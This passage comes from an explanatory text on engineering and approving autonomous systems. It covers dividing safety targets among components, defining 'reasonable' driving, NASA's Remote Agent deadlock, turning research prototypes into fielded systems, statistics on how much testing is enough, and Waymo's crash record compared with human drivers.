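A description can also become wrong when the system moves to a new area. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a proposal on guidance for the UN rules, under which moving a driving system might not require changing its domain if the developer has considered the conditions in the new area. The proposal treats areas with different traffic laws or behaviour separately. This seems right, because two cities can have the same weather, road widths and speed limits while their drivers follow different customs about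 who gives way.

The boundary is even less clear for learned components. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that engineers often use these components because they can't fully specify the domain. Part of the requirement is therefore implicit in the training data.

### Dividing a safety target among components

Leahy and colleagues give the example of a target of fewer than one accident per million hours for a whole car driven in daylight on major highways. Engineers of conventional systems work out how reliable the sensors, control system and actuators must each be for the whole to meet such a target, rather than waiting for a driving record to confirm it.

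In an example with invented numbers, the car must brake for an obstacle once every ten hours, or 100,000 times in a million hours. An accident happens if the sensors miss the obstacle, the planner makes the wrong choice or the brakes fail. The developer divides a limit of one accident per million hours into 0.5 for sensing, 0.2 for planning, 0.2 for braking and 0.1 in reserve for unforeseen causes. Sensing may then fail in at most five encounters per million, and planning and braking in at most two each.

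Adding up the shares is safe even if the failures are related, because two failures that coincide cause one accident, not two. But independence matters when the developer uses redundancy to meet one of the shares. Suppose a camera misses one obstacle in a thousand, which is 200 times the allowed rate, so the developer adds a radar that also misses one in a thousand. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle once in a million encounters, which causes 0.1 accidents per million hours, well within the share for sensing.

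But suppose the radar misses one in ten of the obstacles that the camera misses, perhaps because both do badly in spray or share a power supply. The pair then fails once in 10,000 encounters, which comes to ten accidents per million hours. This is a hundred times the rate if the sensors failed independently and ten times the target for the whole car, although each sensor on its own performs exactly as specified. To stay within the sensing share, the developer must show that the radar misses no more than one in 200 of the obstacles that the camera misses, which testing the two sensors separately can't show.

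Other assumptions can fail as well:

- The figure of one obstacle every ten hours belongs to a particular kind of road. If the car meets obstacles ten times as often in a town, every component has to be ten times as reliable to meet the same target.
- The sum treats planning errors as if they struck at random. A planner that mishandles a certain junction layout will probably mishandle it every time, so its "failure rate" is mostly a measure of how often the car meets that layout.
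- The shares depend on one another. If the sensors detect an obstacle late, perfectly good brakes may not stop the car in time, just as the cliff robot's reaction time and braking both use up the same 0.6 metres.
- An accident may involve no failed component. The sensors might correctly report a stationary object, and the planner might correctly follow its rule for roadside signs, when the object is a person standing still.

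Leahy and colleagues illustrate a related point with the rule that a vehicle must stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. Checking this rule involves what the sensors perceive, what the software decides and what the brakes do, and engineers describe each of these in different terms. They may verify each part and still find it hard to show that the parts together satisfy the rule. Leahy and colleagues therefore want research on how to verify the way a rule is divided into requirements for each part, including whether those requirements are complete.

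### "Reasonable" behaviour

An accident rate leaves out much of what people expect from a driver. The law often covers the rest with words such as "reasonable", which work for humans because drivers, police and judges roughly agree on what they mean. Britain's benchmark of a "careful and competent" driver relies on the same kind of agreement. When the Department for Transport asked what the phrase meant, people described behaviours such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, but no clear definition emerged.

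The Department for Transport considered a numerical target but rejected it because early fleets would produce too little data, benchmarks vary between types of road, and collision figures arrive after the decision to authorise. It drafted ten behavioural principles instead. The British insurance brokers' association reported that the consultation would run until 9 September 2026 and that the final text would go before Parliament the following year (BIBA, 2026). The draft is easier to test than the phrase it interprets, but it still relies on judgement. For example, it says a car should respond to hazards with "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action", which doesn't specify how quickly the car must act.

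For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, more concretely defines a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to qualify for the training programme for driving examiners. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN rules also require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. According to Sidley, the draft rules contained no numerical performance requirements.

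Researchers and companies have tried to replace such words with formulas. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes how Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, proposed "responsibility-sensitive safety" as its own unambiguous interpretation of "reasonable care". It includes a minimum distance between vehicles, calculated so that the car behind can stop if the car in front brakes hard. The calculation is much like the cliff robot's, but it also depends on how hard the car in front might brake, which can't be derived mathematically and has to be assumed. If the company assumes the hardest possible braking, its cars leave gaps that other drivers keep filling. Assuming gentler braking means accepting some collisions.

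Others have looked for the missing numbers in court rulings and recorded driving. German law requires a "sufficient distance", and *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes how Maierhofer and colleagues defined it precisely, using court rulings and the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading. At 100 km/h this gives 50 metres, while a two-second rule gives about 56, and both seem defensible. Yu and colleagues derived thresholds from recorded human driving, using hundreds of lane changes to find how far sideways a car must move before it interferes with another. Such recordings show how people normally drive, which may not be how they should drive. McLachlan and colleagues allow a 5 per cent tolerance on speed limits to match real enforcement, whereas under the British draft cars should simply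 comply with the limits.

Traffic law also has many exceptions, which ordinary logic handles awkwardly. A workshop paper in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) encodes Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic, a notation for duties and permissions in which a specific rule can override a more general one. This notation handles exceptions well, but somebody still has to choose a meaning for a vague term before a program can apply it.

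*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that undefined legal terms are useful because they keep the law flexible and allow it to develop. It proposes following the steps of a German legal analysis and recording each assumption made along the way. If the car later behaves unlawfully, people can find the assumption responsible and challenge it. This aim is more modest and achievable than defining "reasonable" once and for all.

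Ethical requirements are harder still. Leahy and colleagues want common processes and standards for stating ethical, legal and social expectations. They note that engineers used to deal with these at design time, outside verification. That no longer works when the machine makes the decisions, so engineers need to translate the expectations into behaviour they can check. Leahy and colleagues warn that existing specification languages can't express some of these properties, and that some may be undecidable, meaning that no general procedure could settle whether a system has them.

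Even where the languages are adequate, people may disagree about what to write in them. Engineers can test whether a care robot notices that a patient has missed her medicine. If she refuses to take it, the robot could try to persuade her, call her daughter or leave her alone, and engineers could write and verify a rule for any of these actions. But choosing among them involves her consent, her privacy and the law, and engineers have no special authority to make that choice.

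## What separates a research prototype from a system fit to be fielded

Even if the navy and the developer agree on every requirement for the cliff robot, the software that reached its waypoint twenty times in the laboratory may still be unfit for the depot. Researchers wrote it to find out whether an idea works, so it only had to run while they were in the room, on a computer they could restart. At the depot, it must run for years among storekeepers who have never seen the code. Most of the work needed to make it fit for the depot is ordinary engineering that isn't specific to artificial intelligence.

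### Timing and memory

The depot's speed limit of 0.5 metres per second assumes that the robot reacts within 0.1 seconds. A laboratory program usually does, but occasionally it stalls while the operating system does something else or the programming language clears out unused memory. If the delay is 0.2 seconds longer, the robot travels another ten centimetres, which is more than its eight-centimetre margin at the 60-degree limit. In the laboratory this might happen once a month, and someone nearby catches the robot.

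An approver will ask for the longest time the program can take and the most memory it can use. To answer, developers typically remove background tasks, give safety functions priority, reserve all memory at start-up and work out the slowest path through the code. They may also have to give up a convenient language or library.

Graphics processors, which run much of the image-recognition software in robots, are a particular problem. Trompouki and Kosmidis, in *Brook Auto*, write that a memory violation on such a chip often crashes its driver software and forces a restart. They conclude that the programming models they examined can't be used at level D of ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, where D is the strictest level (the reverse of aviation). Large learned models that produce their output piece by piece can also cause delays, because a longer answer takes longer to compute.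 A developer who uses one to control a robot has to limit the length of its answers or keep it out of any function with a deadline.

### Remote Agent before flight

Unpredictable timing also causes race conditions, where the result depends on the order in which parallel parts of a program run. A bad order may come up once in thousands of runs, and a researcher who sees the program freeze will probably just restart it. An approver wants an argument that the program works in every order. NASA's Remote Agent shows how hard it is to make that argument from testing.

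Remote Agent was research software that controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for parts of one week in May 1999. Operators gave it goals instead of lists of commands. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, an executive carried out the schedule, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone worked out what had failed and suggested repairs. Deep Space 1 was built to test new technology, and NASA treated Remote Agent as an experiment, so it did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software. A single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's fault protection could switch it off.

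In April and May 1997, while Remote Agent was still in development, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center examined part of its executive with a model checker, a tool that explores every behaviour of a simplified model of a program. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how the group reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp code to a 500-line model. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks and the checking about one week. The group found five errors, four caused by parallel tasks interrupting each other at bad moments and one that only wasted time. The programmers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found the errors.

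One of the errors was in a routine that monitored the spacecraft for changes. The routine checked whether anything had changed since the previous check and, if nothing had, waited for a signal. If a change came after the check but before the wait began, the signal arrived too early and the routine missed the change. Havelund and colleagues recommended a critical section, which prevents other tasks from running between the check and the wait.

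The Remote Agent team had to fit its program onto the Deep Space 1 spacecraft, which had a 20-megahertz processor and 128 megabytes of memory. The mission's managers allotted Remote Agent 32 megabytes and up to 45 per cent of the processor before anyone knew whether that would be enough. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the team removed the parts of Lisp that only developers need, such as the compiler and debugger, and cut peak memory use in testing to about 29 megabytes. The team also had to change how Lisp switched between parallel tasks, because the original method broke the design rules of the spacecraft's flight software.

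The team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test rigs, so it ran hundreds of variations on less realistic simulators and kept the realistic rigs mainly for the expected course of events. Nayak and colleagues report that the team found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months, whereas Havelund and colleagues give 100 to 200 in 18 months, probably because they counted different things.

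From January 1999, a board of senior team members voted on every proposed fix. It rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten, because each fix changed a program that had already been through several rounds of tests, and time to repeat them was running out. The board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and restrict the experiment so that the bug wouldn't matter. That seems sensible for a two-day experiment with an off switch. It would be harder to defend for a robot that will work in a depot for ten years, since somebody would have to remember the restrictions all that time.

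### The deadlock

Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May. At about seven the next morning, the ground team noticed that it had not shut down the ion engine on schedule. Two tasks in the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. One task had checked for new events and found none, but the event arrived before the task went to sleep. This was the same error as in 1997, in a different part of the code.

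By then Remote Agent had met about 70 per cent of its objectives. The spacecraft was in no danger. The team stopped the experiment, found the missing critical section by late afternoon and wrote a patch, but the Deep Space 1 project declined to send it because nobody had tested it enough. The project judged a recurrence very unlikely and let the unpatched program run a new six-hour scenario that Friday. The deadlock didn't return, and Remote Agent met its remaining objectives, although a separate problem in supporting software interrupted the engine's start-up.

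The deadlock had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. As with the cliff robot's twenty clean runs, a substantial failure rate was still possible. The true rate could have been about one deadlock per hundred hours, which gives a 38 per cent chance of at least one in two days. The test rigs also did not match the spacecraft exactly. Small differences in the operating environment change the order in which tasks run, and Havelund and colleagues think this explains why the error appeared in flight after thousands of clean runs on the ground.

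While the team was still at mission control, Havelund's group tried to find the error independently. On Friday afternoon, some of them picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code. The next day they gave the lines to colleagues without indicating where the error might be, and on Sunday morning the model checker reported the deadlock that had occurred in flight. This is slightly weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because the group already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and people on both sides recognised the pattern from 1997.

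Nobody had checked the faulty code before flight, because the programmers wrote it after the 1997 study ended. That study covered only the executive's core services, with a limited number of tasks, and its simplifications could have hidden other errors. The group was evaluating the checking technology and had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify the whole program. The Remote Agent deadlock was therefore not a failure of formally verified software. Model checking the new code might have prevented it, but so might a less laborious measure, such as requiring reviewers to look for a critical section around every wait. For each serious bug in a developer's records, an approver could reasonably ask where else the developer looked for the same mistake.

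Later missions used formal methods on software intended for operational use. *Mars Code* (2014), an account of a Mars rover's software, describes using these methods to check intricate subsystems for race conditions and deadlocks.

### Borrowed code

Much of the software in a typical research robot consists of open-source packages that other people wrote for other purposes. A researcher who needs obstacle detection downloads a package for it, and as long as the robot works, nobody asks which version is installed. But an approver will want to know where each component came from, what it depends on, what faults people have found in it, and what evidence supports using it for this function.

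*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) examined faults in two leading open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. The team searched 16,851 code changes recorded up to July 2019 for accepted changes labelled with words such as "fix" or "fault". Two researchers then independently identified each bug's cause, its symptoms and the component it affected. They counted 499 bugs, with 13 kinds of cause and 20 kinds of symptom. Some bugs froze a program or stopped it from compiling, while others affected the driving itself, for example by preventing an emergency stop. The total counts some bugs more than once, and without the duplicates Autoware's count falls from 256 to 211.

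*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 1,331 fixes made up to November 2023, 993 of them in Autoware. Chen and colleagues added a category for dependency problems, which arise when software imports the wrong version of an external component or manages its components badly. They also found that certain kinds of bug recur and are harder to get rid of, much as the missing critical section came back in Remote Agent. They looked only at fixes confined to a single file, which makes each fix easier to classify but probably leaves out many faults in how components work together.

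Borrowed driving software also has to work with vehicles its developers may never have tried. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that Tang and colleagues sorted 235 bugs in OpenPilot, another open-source driving program. The largest group, 31 per cent, concerned the interface with different car models, and another 26 per cent concerned planning and control.

None of these counts measures how often a car would crash. They record faults that somebody noticed and repaired, so a careful project can look worse than a careless one. The faults themselves are more useful to an approver, as a list of things to look for.

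*Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262* (Tabani, 2019) measured how well Apollo complied with many of the standard's recommendations on software design, implementation and testing. Tabani was concerned that much driving software comes from the mainstream market and was never meant for cars or any other critical use, so it is uncertain how far it follows safety standards. A component with few known bugs can still fail such an audit because nobody kept the evidence the standard requires.

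To close the gap, the developer first lists every borrowed component and its version, then freezes the versions, tests each component against the robot's own requirements, and replaces or isolates any that fall short. Popular components need this too, because their many users will have found some of the faults, but perhaps not the ones that matter when a robot operates near a stairwell.

### Missing design records

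Suppose the cliff robot's software ignores any sensor reading that lasts less than 50 milliseconds. The student who chose that figure may have had a good reason, such as electrical noise from the motors, but she has graduated and the code contains only the number. This is tolerable for a research group, which can usually ask her or experiment until the robot works. An approver, however, wants to trace each requirement through the design and code to a test, and to see why the designers made the choices that affect safety.

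Design records also allow people to find mistakes early. If a group doesn't write down its requirements or design, reviewers have nothing to check until the code exists. *V&V for Autonomous Systems in a Lifecycle Approach to Securing Trust* (Nielsen, 2018) attributes about 70 per cent of software flaws to the stages before coding, but developers catch only 3.5 per cent of all flaws in those stages, and 21 per cent surface only in operation. These figures come from studies of software in general, so they are at best a rough guide to robots.

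Reconstructing the records afterwards is expensive, and the result is not entirely reliable. An engineer who has to explain the 50 milliseconds will be tempted to find a reason that fits, and may never learn that the student chose that figure for a different motor. It is safer to treat the figure as a guess, measure the noise on the depot's robot and choose the value again.

### Hardware that fails outdoors

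A laboratory robot works on a clean floor, near a charger and within range of the wireless network. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) examined robots outside these conditions, using 44 representative failures from 13 studies of ground robots in search and rescue and in urban military operations. The robots failed on average every 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. The most common sources of physical failure were control systems and effectors, which are the parts a robot uses to act on its surroundings. Manufacturers had designed and tested the robots for a narrow range of conditions, and radio links often lacked the range or capacity needed in cities.

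*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) draws on ten studies and 15 robot models. One study covered a short period during the search of the World Trade Center site, and another followed 13 robots in regular use over two years. Those 13 averaged about eight hours between failures and were available less than half the time. By the usual formula for availability, this means the average failure put a robot out of action for longer than it had been running.

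If failures occur at a constant rate, a depot robot with Carlson's figures would complete between a quarter and two-thirds of its eight-hour shifts without a failure. That may be tolerable for carrying spare parts, but Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004) held in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* that reliability must be guaranteed before robots are used for work such as mine clearing or handling nuclear waste. Achieving that reliability requires sealed connectors, tests with heat, dust, water and vibration, and enough running hours to estimate a failure rate.

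These robots are more than twenty years old, and current machines may fail much less often. The failure rates also don't apply to robots driven by large learned models, which can drop a load or misread an instruction even when every motor and sensor works. A useful field study of such robots would have to record failed tasks as well as broken parts.

### Experts standing by

In many demonstrations, the person who wrote the software stands next to the robot. When it loses its position, she carries it back to the start and resets it, and the published success rate may not account for this. In one of the studies Carlson reviewed, 94 per cent of failures suspended the robot's task until somebody repaired it. In others, people in the field could repair about two-thirds of the failures, but this helps only where someone there knows how.

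Robots still need this help after they leave the laboratory. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) found that unmanned systems needed many more technicians for repair and preventive maintenance than manned ones, and called for vehicles that monitor themselves and send diagnostic information to remote locations.

An approver will ask who will reset the robot in the depot. To answer accurately, the developer has to log every intervention, however small, and repeat the trials with no experts on site, only the storekeepers and the manual. Some interventions will show that the robot lacks a feature. For example, if people keep carrying it back to its starting point, it needs a way to recover its position, or at least to stop safely and call for help.

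### Averages that hide rare failures

Research papers commonly report an average over a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases that research groups use to compare methods. Suppose the cliff robot completes 990 of 1,000 simulated journeys, a 99 per cent success rate that could easily be the best in its field. If 20 of those journeys pass close to a stairwell and all ten failures are among them, the robot falls on half of its journeys past a stairwell, and in the real depot it may make that journey every morning. An approver therefore wants results for each condition and an explanation of every failure.

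Choosing test cases systematically helps but may still miss a dangerous combination. The Remote Agent team tested its planner with cases in which every pair of parameter values occurred together at least once. These tests found most of the planner's 211 reported problems. However, one later problem depended on three quantities at once: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation pictures, and the length of a turn. The tests had also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, while real ones could take over an hour. After managers shortened the experiment from six days to two, the planner sometimes ran out of time before it found a plan.

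The team then identified 25 moments at which the form of the plan would change and tested 88 start times at or around them. It found two more bugs and estimated that planning would still fail at about 0.5 per cent of possible start times, so it prepared a fallback procedure for those cases. This kind of testing requires someone who understands the planner well enough to know where it might break, and a public benchmark can't provide that knowledge.

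### Why the gaps stay open

Researchers advance their careers by showing that a machine can do something new. A student who spends a year working out when an existing routine fails may help everyone who reuses it, but she will find her result harder to publish than a classmate who makes a robot fold laundry. Grants often end with a demonstration. The organisation that would benefit most from the missing work, such as the navy in the depot example, may not yet know that it wants the robot, so it isn't funding that work.

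The necessary methods may already exist. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* calls mobile robots "notoriously unreliable" and notes that their designers have made little use of established reliability engineering. Remote Agent had more verification than most research software, yet the people who found its errors in 1997 had no budget to continue. After the experiment, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published the headline *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), and the two laboratories behind the program nominated it for NASA's Software of the Year award. The headline was accurate, but the objectives were to demonstrate new abilities, such as planning on board and recovering from simulated faults. Remote Agent shows that a program can meet all its objectives and still contain an unrepaired deadlock, though one project can't show how money is divided across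 a whole field.

Funders could change this fairly cheaply by paying for a verification report alongside the demonstration, or by accepting a well-documented failure as a research result. It is less clear whether they should do so for every project.

### Rebuilding or reusing the prototype

Many engineers would say that a prototype should be built without much rigour. Its purpose is to find out what to build, and most prototypes are never developed further, so careful records and worst-case timing analysis would mostly be wasted on them. Early rigour can also do harm, because a team that has spent six months verifying a design is reluctant to drop it. On this view, the researchers should build something quickly, learn from it and throw it away, and a different team should then build the fielded system properly from written requirements.

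The argument for rebuilding a prototype makes sense for research, but it assumes that somebody will pay for the second system. A manager who has watched the prototype work may see no reason to buy it again. Rebuilding also discards the fixes for the bugs that testing found. The old code often has no note of why those fixes are there, and programmers who start again can repeat the old mistakes. The executive's deadlock, for example, was in newer code that repeated an error already found in older code.

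Reuse, by contrast, preserves the fixes along with the undocumented guesses, and the evidence for a component may not hold in its new surroundings. Even so, the Pentagon's instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September 2026, makes "Default to Enterprise Reuse" a basic principle, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. It directs the department to consider existing, open-source and commercial software before it develops anything new. Reuse can save a great deal of money if the evidence comes with the software. Otherwise, the new user has to produce that evidence, and rebuilding a small component may be cheaper.

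For most robots, it is probably better to decide part by part what to rebuild and what to keep. In the cliff robot, the developer could rebuild the circuit that cuts power at an edge, since it is small and a person's safety depends on it, and keep the laboratory's map software, whose mistakes would then mostly cause delays. Whether or not the developer keeps the code, it should keep the prototype's test cases, logs and list of known failures, because they are useful to both teams. Researchers can make that possible with little extra work by recording versions, interventions and the reasons for unusual numbers as they go.

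Developers can also keep experimenting after a system is in service. Nielsen recommends "sidecar" processors, an approach from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which run new functions on live sensor data without interfering with the verified software. A developer could try a new cliff detector this way for months while the old one stays in control.

### Code written by AI

AI coding tools can now translate or rewrite a prototype in a fraction of the time a team would need, but they don't make the result any better verified. The same Pentagon instruction, which the department's chief information officer signed on 31 August 2026, states that AI-generated code "will be considered unverified input". *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that such code must go through the same kinds of review and security testing as code written by hand, and that a human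 must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical for safety or security. Developers remain fully accountable for the code and must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test it, similar to the list of components that approvers want for borrowed software.

The rule treats AI-written code roughly like a package downloaded from a stranger, which seems right. Its weak point is the human reviewer. Remote Agent lacked a critical section, an omission of a few words in code that looked reasonable, and capable programmers and more than 300 hours of tests failed to catch it. A reviewer who has to approve thousands of generated lines a day is unlikely to do better by reading them. The rule applies the same review to AI-written tests, which matters because a model that misunderstands a requirement may write faulty code and a test that the code passes.

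## How much testing and simulation is enough

Remote Agent ran for more than 300 hours in system-level tests without the deadlock that later stopped it in flight. To decide how many hours would have been enough, an approver has to choose the highest acceptable failure rate and how confident to be that the true rate is lower. The required test time can be calculated from these two choices, and it can range from a few months for a large fleet to hundreds of thousands of years for a single machine.

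### The length of a failure-free test

Suppose a machine fails on any one trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The approver picks a confidence level *C*, usually 95 per cent, and wants a test so long that a machine as bad as *p* would rarely pass it:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*)/ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so at 95 per cent confidence

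*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. The formula also works for hours or miles, with *p* as the failure rate per hour or per mile.

For a target of one failure per million hours, the test takes 3 million hours. A large company could afford to run a thousand vehicles day and night, which would accumulate 24,000 hours a day and finish the test in 125 days.

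Aviation engineers commonly set the limit for failures that would destroy an airliner at one per billion hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take about 3 billion hours of testing without such a failure. One machine running continuously would need about 342,000 years, and a fleet of a thousand would need about 342 years.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to measure their safety by road deaths. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles. Schneier, in *AI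 vs. Human Drivers*, cites the paper to argue for measures other than side-by-side comparisons.

Passing such a test means that a machine exactly at the limit would have passed only one time in twenty, not that there is a 95 per cent chance that the tested machine meets its target. Even a machine ten times better than the limit fails about a quarter of the time, so a developer should start with a machine much better than it needs to be.

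### Failures and software changes during the test

The formula assumes that each condition occurs as often in testing as it will in real use. Three million hours on empty motorways would reveal little about streets near schools. It also assumes that somebody notices every failure and that the trials are independent. A thousand cars running the same software through the same storm amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials.

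One failure raises the required total from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, and a second raises it to 6.3/*p*. In the million-hour example, one failure extends the test from 125 days to 198. The tester should set this rule in advance, because someone who keeps extending the test until the machine passes will approve too many bad machines.

Repairing a fault undermines the test evidence more than the failure itself does. After the developer changes the software, the earlier hours apply to a different version, so strictly the count restarts at zero. Developers can reasonably object that most repairs affect very little, but they then need an argument about what the change could affect, and they can't base it on test hours alone. A company that updates its cars every few weeks may never complete a 275-million-mile test of any single version.

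Leahy and colleagues raise a more basic objection to collecting the evidence on the road. The developer would have to deploy an unverified system for a long time while the data built up, exposing the public to the risk that the test is supposed to rule out.

### Failure rates too low to test

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the billion-hour problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Redundancy appears to offer a way round it. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and a voting circuit takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the combination could be highly reliable even though each version is fairly unreliable. The developer could then test each version for a manageable time and calculate the reliability of the combination.

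Butler and Finelli objected that engineers cannot assume redundant programs fail independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separate programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because different programmers find the same parts of a problem hard. Showing that the versions rarely fail together would take about as much testing as the complete system needs, so redundancy may well make the system more reliable without reducing the testing required.

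Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They used Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a degree of belief and adjusts it as evidence arrives. If an assessor with almost no prior knowledge watches a system run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it survives a further *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a thousand hours without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another thousand, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another billion.

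Littlewood and Strigini claimed that nobody can demonstrate such reliability in advance by watching the system run. They did not claim that it is impossible to achieve, and some airliner software may well have it.

### What earlier evidence can save

Few assessors start out knowing nothing about a system. By the time road testing begins, engineers have reviewed the design, tested the components and perhaps operated an earlier version for years. Assessors who use Bayesian methods can count this evidence and shorten the road test.

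Suppose, as an invented example, that earlier evidence justifies 90 per cent confidence that a car is good, meaning that its death rate is at most a hundredth of the limit *p*. A cautious assessor assigns the other 10 per cent to a rate just above the limit, the possibility that is hardest to rule out. The odds that the car is good are then 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1. A good car is slightly more likely than a bad one to complete each mile without a death, so *n* miles without a death multiply the odds by about e^(0.99*pn*). Raising them from 9 to 19 takes about 0.75/*p* miles, which is 69 million miles instead of 275 million. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply this pessimistic form of Bayesian reasoning to road tests in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

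The saving depends heavily on the assessor's initial belief. An assessor who starts at 50 per cent still needs the full 3/*p*, and one who starts at 95 per cent needs no test at all, which ought to make an approver suspicious. A single death early in testing would also reverse the belief, turning odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the car into about 11 to 1 against it.

An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that a system meets the airliner target would still need to test it for about 86,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evidence from the development process or from similar products could justify enough initial confidence to make the test feasible. Prior evidence is most useful where testing is already nearly feasible, as it now is for road deaths.

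### Waymo's driving record

Waymo's safety data page, *Safety Impact*, reports that the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million. Quartz (2026) gives a total of more than 220 million through March. At that pace, roughly 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet could drive another 275 million in about 16 months.

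Waymo compares its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its researchers build this benchmark from police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury rate because, by a federal estimate, 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. They do not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, and they count Waymo's crashes regardless of fault.

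| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts were calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals were calculated from those counts using a standard Poisson method, with the benchmark assumed to be exact, so they account for random variation but not for errors in the benchmark.

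Chance clearly does not explain the injury results. Even the three serious crashes are too few for chance to explain, although one more or one fewer would noticeably change the percentage. The improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent, while rear-end injury crashes fell by 48 per cent.

Both critics and supporters can make the mistake of comparing crash rates that use different units. In 2022 the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 rather than the 3.3 makes it look much worse than it is.

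### Checks from outside the company

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, dealt with under-reporting without raising the human figure. They read the narratives of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised test vehicles and counted those where at least two of the three judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles through 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent interval 60 to 75), and the rate for non-fatal injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

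Some comparisons between Waymo and human drivers rest on too few crashes to be conclusive. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent higher than the human rate, but this figure is based on three crashes, and its uncertainty interval runs from 62 per cent lower to 269 per cent higher. Waymo's later data, from more than five times the mileage, show a rate of injury crashes with cyclists 86 per cent below the human rate.

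The two benchmarks also differ, with Waymo expecting human drivers in San Francisco to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues giving 1.27. The lower figure covers the whole urbanised area in earlier years, and it neither corrects for unreported crashes nor gives extra weight to dense neighbourhoods. Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90 per cent below the first benchmark but only about 47 per cent below the second. The second comparison is unfair to Waymo, which has to report even minor alleged injuries. Still, it suggests that the evidence that Waymo has a lower injury crash rate than human drivers is much stronger than the evidence for how much lower it is.

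Insurance claims provide another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent-model vehicles. The reinsurer Swiss Re made that comparison together with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every company that files federal reports, which requires no mileage data. Its results agree with Waymo's on intersections and single-vehicle crashes, but they can't show how often crashes happen.

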